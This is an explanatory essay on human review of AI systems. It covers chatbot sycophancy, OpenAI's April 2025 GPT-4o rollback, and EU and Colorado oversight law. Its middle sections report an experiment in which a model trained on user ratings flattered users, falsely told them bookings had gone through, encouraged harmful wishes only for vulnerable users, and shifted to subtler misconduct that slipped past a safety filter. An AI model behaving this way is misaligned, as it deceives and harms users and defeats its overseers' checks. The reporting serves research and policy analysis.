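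The hotline workers' overrides would have been more useful as a warning of a fault than as training labels. If a program miscalculates a family's record, a model retrained on the workers' corrections may learn to compensate for the faulty numbers, then make new errors once somebody repairs the program. When overrides rise suddenly, developers should first check the calculation.

In the bail courts, as in microlending, only one kind of override produces an outcome to learn from. Here, it occurs when a judge releases someone the algorithm would have detained. Based on the published percentages, judges made about 3,300 of these overrides and detained about 3,800 people the algorithm would have released. High-risk defendants released against the recommendation broke the rules 14.8 percentage points more often than low-risk defendants released as recommended, so the outcomes supported the algorithm's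 ranking of the two groups.

Angelova and colleagues built models trained on the judges' decisions instead of the outcomes, one imitating the more skilled judges and the other the less skilled, using only the information available to the original algorithm. The two models performed almost identically, both slightly worse than the algorithm. The less skilled judges had been 3.5 points worse than the algorithm, but most of that gap came from inconsistency, which disappeared in the imitation. The more skilled judges had been 1.5 points better than the algorithm, but the imitation lost that advantage because it depended on information the model didn't have.

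The imitations could keep only the habits that both groups shared. For example, judges in both groups were 13 to 15 points less likely to release people on probation or parole than other defendants with the same risk score. Retraining on overrides would therefore have preserved the judges' common habits but lost what the best judges knew. To pass that knowledge on, the court would have to record what those judges noticed, such as whether a defendant could afford bail or needed drug treatment, and include it in the data for the next version.

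## User ratings, expert testers and the release of chatbots

Recruiters and judges decide about other people, but chatbot users mostly rate answers to their own questions. A model trained on those ratings comes to echo the views and wishes of whoever is using it, rather than copy a predecessor's decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or the users' interests. In April 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw a ChatGPT update within days because it was sycophantic. Some of the company's testers had sensed a problem before the release.

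### From a thumbs-up to a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates its chat models. Developers first train a general language model on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, each response receives a score called a reward signal, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, based on whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for its models' behaviour) and whether users like it.

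A user's click rates only one answer, so the developer needs a way to predict how users would rate others. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model, which estimates whether a user would give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers can also train a reward model on users' choices between two answers. According to the Wall Street Journal's *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, ChatGPT offered such choices millions of times a day. Early versions of GPT-4o trained heavily on user signals did well with people but hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning.

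The weight of each signal matters as much as the signal itself. As an invented example, let $q$ be an answer's score on everything except popularity, $u$ its predicted approval and $w$ the weight of approval:

$$R = (1-w)\,q + w\,u.$$

Suppose a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer has $q = 0.8$ and $u = 0.4$, and a flattering one has $q = 0.5$ and $u = 0.9$. With $w = 0.30$, the candid answer scores 0.68 and the flattering one 0.62. Two teams then each propose a change that would raise $w$ by 0.05. With either change alone, the candid answer still scores higher, by 0.66 to 0.64. With both, $w$ rises to 0.40, the flattering answer scores higher by 0.66 to 0.64, and training starts to favor flattery. The teams would not discover this by testing each change separately.

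The hiring managers' opposite tastes partly cancel out in the training data, but chatbot users' tastes may not, because the conversation often reveals what the user thinks. Two people with opposing politics may both reward agreement, and a model can agree with each of them. Lambert quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer.

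Ratings also come too early to measure some of what matters. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that the answer people want to hear about a relationship or a hard decision often differs from the one that serves them best. Regret or progress shows up weeks later, when users are no longer rating the answer.

### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a model on such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already undergone safety training. Other language models played the users, who talked about personal problems, asked for help with a booking, wanted advice about a risky habit or raised political questions. After each round of conversations, the researchers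 trained the model on the simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users' self-destructive wishes, agreed with extreme political opinions and told users that failed bookings had gone through, because the simulated users rewarded these answers.

In one version of the personal-problems setting, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from cues in the conversation and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The fault appears only with the people it harms, unlike the shared habit in the hiring company, which affects every shortlist.

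The researchers then tried two safeguards. Mixing in standard safety data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but no version of this filter worked well in every setting. In some, the model replaced obvious misconduct with subtler forms that the filter missed.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change. Safety data improved some scores without much reducing the harmful behaviour, so a developer could have concluded that the safeguard had worked. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting outputs from the kinds of conversation used in training. Reviewers would need to read 149 such conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fault that occurs in 2% of them, by the formula for random audits. If only one in 20 real conversations were of that kind,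 reviewers sampling from all of them would need to read about 3,000.

This is one of the few experiments to follow feedback through a check and into retraining, but software both did the checking and played the users. The researchers also chose settings where they expected problems. The results show what training can do if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do.

### How much people prefer agreement

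In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) looked for the sources of sycophancy in real ratings and in deployed models. They counted agreement as a fault only when the user's claim called for correction or doubt. An automated grader made this judgment and matched the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 test items.

The researchers first examined three public datasets in which people chose between answers. For each, they calculated how often people preferred the more agreeable answer and how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The rest were ties.

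| Data set | Who chose | More agreeable answer preferred | Less agreeable answer preferred | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as users | 35.5% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | 28.4% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

The preference for agreement is weak overall, and some of it is legitimate, since people should prefer agreement when they are right. But when users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment. This fits Schulman's suspicion, although the collections differ in other ways. None of the collections contains thumbs-up clicks from ChatGPT, and the researchers did not train a model on the choices. A weak preference could still have a large effect, as it did in Glickman and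 Sharot's face experiment.

Replacing users with an AI judge may not remove the pressure to agree with users. Bhattacharjee and colleagues selected 20 values, such as empathy, as likely to favour agreement, and asked a language model to write grading instructions for them. The instructions for supportiveness rewarded answers that validated the user's views. A small model trained to satisfy these instructions agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the instructions favoured the opposite values.

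The largest effect came from personalisation, which needed no retraining. When researchers placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 and 21.4 percentage points and by 7 on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The profiles were synthetic, so these figures don't show how common the problem is in daily use, but they suggest that a tester with an empty account could miss sycophancy that appears once the system has information about its user.

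### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including fresher data, better use of memory and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It has not published the weights. Its head of model behaviour, Joanne Jang, said the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*.

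The new version went through four kinds of check:

- Offline evaluations ran it on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality.
- Experts talked to it at length in what the company calls "vibe checks", using the Model Spec and their own judgment.
- Safety evaluations looked mainly for harm that a malicious user could do, and also tested answers on high-stakes subjects such as health.
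- A/B tests gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices and usage with those of people on the existing version.

The offline results generally looked good, and the A/B tests suggested that users liked the update, but some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy that could have checked their concern. It had to weigh the testers' subjective impressions against the good test results, and it decided to release the update.

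For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that users in the A/B test were more likely to return each day to this version, known internally as HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to validate people, and three employees said the team opened a discussion channel about sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding.

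The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that the model flattered them absurdly. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The rollback did not fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the late-March version OpenAI restored was one of "the last couple of" updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

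### Why the A/B test couldn't catch it

The A/B test measured the same kind of approval that the model had learned to get. In the invented example, users rate the flattering answer 0.9 and the candid one 0.4. An A/B test would compare these ratings and favour the flattering answer, whatever weight the developers had chosen.

The test used new people, so it could have shown that the reward model had predicted approval badly or that the update annoyed users in some unexpected way, but not that users approved of responses that didn't serve their interests. Counting return visits couldn't reveal this either, because people may return to a chatbot for its flattery.

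Among the other automated checks, the behavioural evaluations were not broad or deep enough to detect sycophancy, and the safety evaluations mostly concerned a different danger. That left the expert testers, who judged the model partly against the Model Spec, which explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Their standard didn't depend on whether users clicked thumbs-up. This was human review in the narrow sense, but the testers could not stop the launch.

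Users liked the update in the test but ridiculed it days later. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe the complaints as coming from OpenAI's most vocal users, who may not resemble the people in the test. Praise for one's own idea can also seem deserved, while the same praise for a stranger's "soggy cereal cafe", one of the examples that circulated, is plainly empty. If so, publicity helped people notice the flattery by showing them the model's replies to others, which no single user saw in the test.

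### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability and personality faults as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative or A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight and sometimes let volunteers try a version early.

The tests were in place within months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy score of 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, a random sample of responses showed that sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users. But the fixed test has a weakness similar to the A/B test's, because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the same grading method produced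 both scores, the model was trained on the measure later used to test it. The sample from live traffic is better evidence, though it would also miss any sycophancy that the grader fails to detect.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental-health problems, but still poor at noticing harmful patterns over a long conversation. In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental-health experts, OpenAI reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. Its 2026 safety documentation for GPT-5.5 Instant includes tests in which simulated users hold extended conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and OpenAI listed similar tests for an August 2026 update. These tests address the weakness the psychiatrists found, though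 emotional reliance is a different fault from sycophancy.

A low average rate of sycophancy can also hide higher rates in particular subjects. Anthropic's classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) report in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* that none of the sycophancy tests they reviewed measured how people perceive the behaviour. An automated score is therefore a poor replacement for the expert testers who noticed something in April.

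It is harder to tell whether testers' impressions can now stop a release, because companies seldom announce the versions they hold back. OpenAI describes an alignment evaluation that GPT-6 Astra had to pass before even internal use. So the company lets some behavioural tests block a model, but a test for dangerous misalignment may not detect flattery.

OpenAI continued to use user feedback. The component of GPT-5 that chose which model answered each question kept learning from signals that included users' preferences. Some users found GPT-5 cold, and in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In a later memo, quoted in a Wall Street Journal story that Mint reprinted, Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". According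 to the story, he thought the company had mitigated the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from the engagement it brought.

In 2026 some users still said ChatGPT was as sycophantic as ever, while a reporter's five informal tests in TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless* suggested it had become less so. The measurements from 2025 are stronger evidence that sycophancy fell, but companies still had a commercial reason to train chatbots on users' approval.

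### Vague impressions and false alarms

There is a reasonable case for the decision to launch. Lambert writes that odd models are common, that it can be very hard to say what is wrong with one, and that testers can talk themselves into thinking a model is good or bad. A company that stopped whenever a tester felt uneasy might release very little. Hindsight also makes the testers' judgment look better in this case. The public heard about their doubts because the launch went badly, and companies don't publish post-mortems on updates that felt slightly off but turned out fine.

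This objection could be serious. Suppose, for illustration, that ten out of 100 candidate versions have a serious behavioural fault. Testers feel uneasy about eight of those ten, and also about 27 of the 90 sound ones. Only eight of their 35 warnings (23%) are correct, and blocking a release after every warning would hold back 27 good versions.

But the company can run a follow-up test on each flagged version before deciding whether to release it. If that test gave the right answer nine times out of ten, the company would stop about seven of the eight faulty versions that the testers had flagged and only about three of the 27 sound ones. It would still miss the two faulty versions that the testers had not flagged.

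One such test would be a blind comparison. Twenty people who had not worked on the update could each read answers from the old and new versions to the same prompts, without knowing which was which, and say which version flattered the user more. If the two versions were equally flattering, 15 or more of the 20 would pick the new one only about 2% of the time. Some prompts should include a user profile, given what Bhattacharjee and colleagues found about personalisation. The comparison would not show whether the old version was already too flattering, so the readers would also need to judge each answer against the Model Spec.

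Delays would have been a modest burden for OpenAI, which had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had raised false alarms about 30% of the releases, following up would have meant one or two unnecessary delays. The harm from a mistake was much less certain. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental-health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. These cases are reason enough to spend a few more days on a warning about excessive validation, although they don't prove that the chatbot caused the crises, and the April update was live for only a few days.

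Testers have their own tastes, and before the update the same team had helped make ChatGPT warmer. Training on their impressions would pull the model towards those tastes. OpenAI would therefore get more independent information by keeping these impressions out of the training data and using them to decide what to investigate before a release.

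## What the law asks of human review

OpenAI could decide how much weight to give its testers' doubts. Employers that use software to choose between applicants will have less freedom, because the European Union and Colorado have written human review into their rules for such systems. The European rules also mention feedback loops by name.

### Two duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special requirements for "high-risk" systems, including tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates. Because the hypothetical company built the shortlisting tool for its own use, in Europe it would be both the provider, who must design the system to comply, and the deployer, who must use it properly.

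The high-risk requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for stand-alone systems such as the shortlisting tool, and in August 2027 for systems embedded in products such as machinery. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for embedded ones, delays of 16 and 12 months according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendment.

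One of the postponed duties deals directly with the loop. Article 15(4), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, covers high-risk systems that "continue to learn" once they are on sale or in use. Providers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible, and address any such loops with "appropriate mitigation measures". These measures could include human review, reference data, or discarding labels that the model influenced, as in the hospital simulations.

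Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article also names automation bias as something they must be able to remain aware of. A separate article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

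### What the two articles leave open

Article 14 doesn't limit how closely an overseer's judgment may follow the AI's output. Being aware of automation bias is a weak substitute for independence, since a note saying the suggestions came from AI made little difference in the New York labelling experiment. The article also doesn't require the overseer to be someone other than the user, so the company could appoint its hiring managers, whose shared habits skew the tool.

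Neither article says how many cases to check or how to select them. Article 14 does set a minimum for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. In most cases, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers could have set a similar minimum for hiring, but they let the amount of oversight depend on the risk and the context. A company that reviewed only complaints could argue that it had complied, even though complaints leave out most of the errors its managers share.

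It is also unclear whether Article 15(4) covers the shortlisting tool. The tool doesn't change while managers use it. The company retrains it offline and releases a new version every quarter. On a narrow reading, a system continues to learn only if it adapts during use, and each quarterly version is a new, fixed system. The Act's preamble gives this reading some support, because it describes adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use.

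The broad reading fits the purpose of the article better. Outputs influence later inputs in the same way whether the model updates every second or every three months. Under a narrow reading, providers could avoid the duty by saving up feedback and retraining in batches. Until a court or regulator settles the question, a cautious company would assume the duty applies.

Even under the narrow reading, the company would still have duties under Article 10, which requires providers to examine training data for bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs, and to take measures against the bias they find. These duties apply whether or not the system continues to learn. The company would therefore need to have each quarter's labels checked before training on them, but Article 10 doesn't specify who should check them or against what standard.

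The 2026 amendment makes one part of that check easier by extending to deployers a legal basis for using sensitive personal data, in exceptional cases, to detect and correct bias. According to its preamble, deployers' actions can also lead to harmful bias. A company that buys a shortlisting tool could, for example, rely on this legal basis to compare results by ethnic origin if it had no other way to find the bias. The amendment also softens the duty to make staff competent in AI, so that companies must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy rather than ensure it.

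### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. It applies from 1 January 2027 to technology that "materially influences" important decisions about people in areas such as employment, lending and housing. To meet that test, the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking people or narrowing the choice.

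Influence is hard to prove from outside, so the state's attorney general adopted rules on 19 November 2026 that reverse the burden of proof. Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruiter's account that quotes the adopted text, explains how they work. If a system produces a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person, and the deployer reviews it "before or during the decision-making process", the rules presume that it materially influenced the decision. The deployer can rebut the presumption, and Staney lists the following as evidence that counts:

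- The decision-maker carried out "an independent review or analysis of substantial information, other than the ADMT output" (ADMT stands for automated decision-making technology).
- The decision-maker "had the time reasonably necessary" for that review.
- The decision-maker had the authority to conduct their own review.
- The decision-maker had expertise in the subject.
- The deployer "made a decision that was not consistent with the ADMT output".

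In a hiring example from the rules, a manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and also sees each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. An employer can't rebut it if the manager picks whoever the tool ranked first and checks nothing else.

The shortlisting tool falls between these two cases. When a manager sees ten of 200 applicants and interviews them carefully, the company may have good evidence for those ten, but it has none for the other 190, whose files nobody opened. The tool arguably decided the outcome for those 190 by narrowing the choice, which the statute counts as influence whether or not a presumption applies.

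Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce to an October draft of the rules, which applied the presumption when the output was consistent with the decision. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption would apply even when a trained reviewer independently reached the same conclusion. Crenshaw also argued that it removes the incentive to review.

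The first point is correct, since agreement alone can't show that anyone copied the tool. But the company, unlike an applicant, can find out by hiding the score from managers in a random sample of cases, which is a good reason to put the burden of proof on the company. The second point leaves out that a documented review is how the company rebuts the presumption.

The last item on Staney's list is less helpful. A decision against the tool's advice is reasonable evidence that the tool didn't determine that decision, but little evidence about the others. A company that treated disagreement as proof of independence might encourage its managers to reject a few suggestions every quarter. The more skilled bail judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the less skilled ones.

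A successful rebuttal takes the decision outside the law, so the applicant loses the rights that the statute attaches to covered systems, even though the rebuttal doesn't show that the decision was fair. California's rules, which take effect on the same day, also exclude systems on the basis of human involvement, since they cover only those that make significant decisions without it (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision.

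The Colorado rules may have little immediate effect. Staney reports that in early December they had been adopted but were not yet final, and that a court order in a case brought by the AI company xAI has paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation.

### Review after a rejection

Colorado gives people a second route to human review. If a covered system influences a rejection, the company must tell the applicant within 30 days what role the system played. The applicant can then ask for "meaningful human review", which the company must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. According to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026), the rules also set out when a company may refuse.

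The statute defines this review in more detail than Article 14 defines oversight. The reviewer must have training and the authority to change the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence available, and understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must not "default to the system output", and Staney reports that AI may not assist in the review. These conditions rule out a reviewer who copies the tool, but not one who changes the tool's score and stays close to it.

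Reviews may finish too late to correct the data used to train the next version of the tool. The company has 30 days to notify a rejected applicant and 45 days to complete a review, so even an applicant who asks for a review immediately could wait until 75 days after the rejection for the result. In a 91-day quarter, any rejection after the first 16 days could then enter the training data before its review is finished. The statute doesn't require the company to correct the label afterwards.

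Review on request also reaches only the people who ask for it. As with complaints, a company that handles each request separately could reverse several rejections of people over fifty without noticing the pattern.

### Records for the shortlisting tool

Colorado requires deployers to keep, for at least three years, the records needed to demonstrate compliance. The statute's examples are version identifiers, changelogs and documentation of important changes made to reduce risk. These would help an investigator establish which version of a system rejected an applicant, but the company would need other records to show that human review was genuine, and further records to show that the review corrected drift.

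| Record | Does it show that review was real? | Does it show that drift was corrected? |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent and documents opened for each applicant | Partly; the person could still have followed the score | No |
| A verdict entered before the score appears | Yes, for that verdict | No |
| A log of overrides | Weakly; people can edit an output and still follow it | No |
| Agreement with the tool when the score is hidden and when it is visible, on random cases | Yes; it gives an estimate of dependence | No |
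| The source of every training label | It shows whether reviewers' corrections reached the data | Partly; it doesn't show what the model learned |
| Every version's results on the same reference cases, by age group | No | Yes, if the reference labels are sound |

The evidence that Staney lists for rebuttal belongs mainly in the first three rows. A company could have all of it and its tool could still drift. In the linear illustration, the unfair gap grew over two updates even though a fifth of the cases were reviewed blind, and the company could have had complete files on its managers' and reviewers' work for both quarters.

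More independent managers could even make the final gap larger. With that amount of blind review and a managers' dependence of 0.5, the tool ended at 7.3 points. If the managers stopped following the tool altogether, which would help the company rebut the presumption, the end point would be

$$0.8 \times 10 + 0.2 \times 2 = 8.4.$$

The managers' own bias would then enter the labels in full. Independent managers may also catch the tool's mistakes, so this is not a reason for managers to copy it. But the Colorado presumption is about whether a person or a machine made the decision, and drift can come from either.

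The last row of the table comes closest to what Article 15(4) requires. To show that it had reduced the influence of biased outputs as far as possible, the company would need to measure bias across versions and compare the result with what other measures could have achieved. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), came closer to this. It said developers should tell deployers how to monitor a system, including with aggregate data where appropriate. That would not have helped here, because the statute doesn't count a company as a developer if it builds a tool only for its own use.

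### Can mandated oversight legitimise a flawed system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm. In his view, people mostly can't do the oversight that the policies expect of them. The policies therefore give agencies and the public false confidence in flawed systems, and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the results. If the shortlisting tool treated older applicants unfairly, for example, the company could blame the manager who made the final choice.

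The evidence on the first step is mixed. Child-welfare workers resisted miscalculated scores. But the bail judges had authority, expertise and information beyond the score, much as Colorado's list requires, and most of them did worse than the algorithm. The second step is a serious risk wherever human involvement exempts a system from the rules, because a company then has a reason to add a person even if that person improves nothing.

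One argument for a legal duty is that it at least creates evidence and makes somebody responsible for that evidence. Staney, who has worked in recruitment for 20 years, can't remember anyone asking a recruiter to show how they decided on a candidate, although employers tracked how fast recruiters worked. Records could also help applicants. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the Colorado rules, Kerry Thornhill argues that people need to know the grounds for a decision before they can challenge it, and proposes keeping records of what reviewers actually considered.

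This reply addresses the worry about responsibility better than the worry about false confidence. Under Colorado's presumption, an employer can no longer escape the law just by saying that a person made the final choice. But detailed records of a careful process could make a biased tool look more trustworthy than it is, unless the company must also record how the tool's results change.

Green would instead require evidence before adoption. A government agency would have to justify using the algorithm, show that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review. Green wrote about governments, but a private employer could apply the same standard to its reviewers. Before using their labels in a quarterly update, the hiring company would test the reviewers on reference cases, showing them the tool's score for some cases and hiding it for others.
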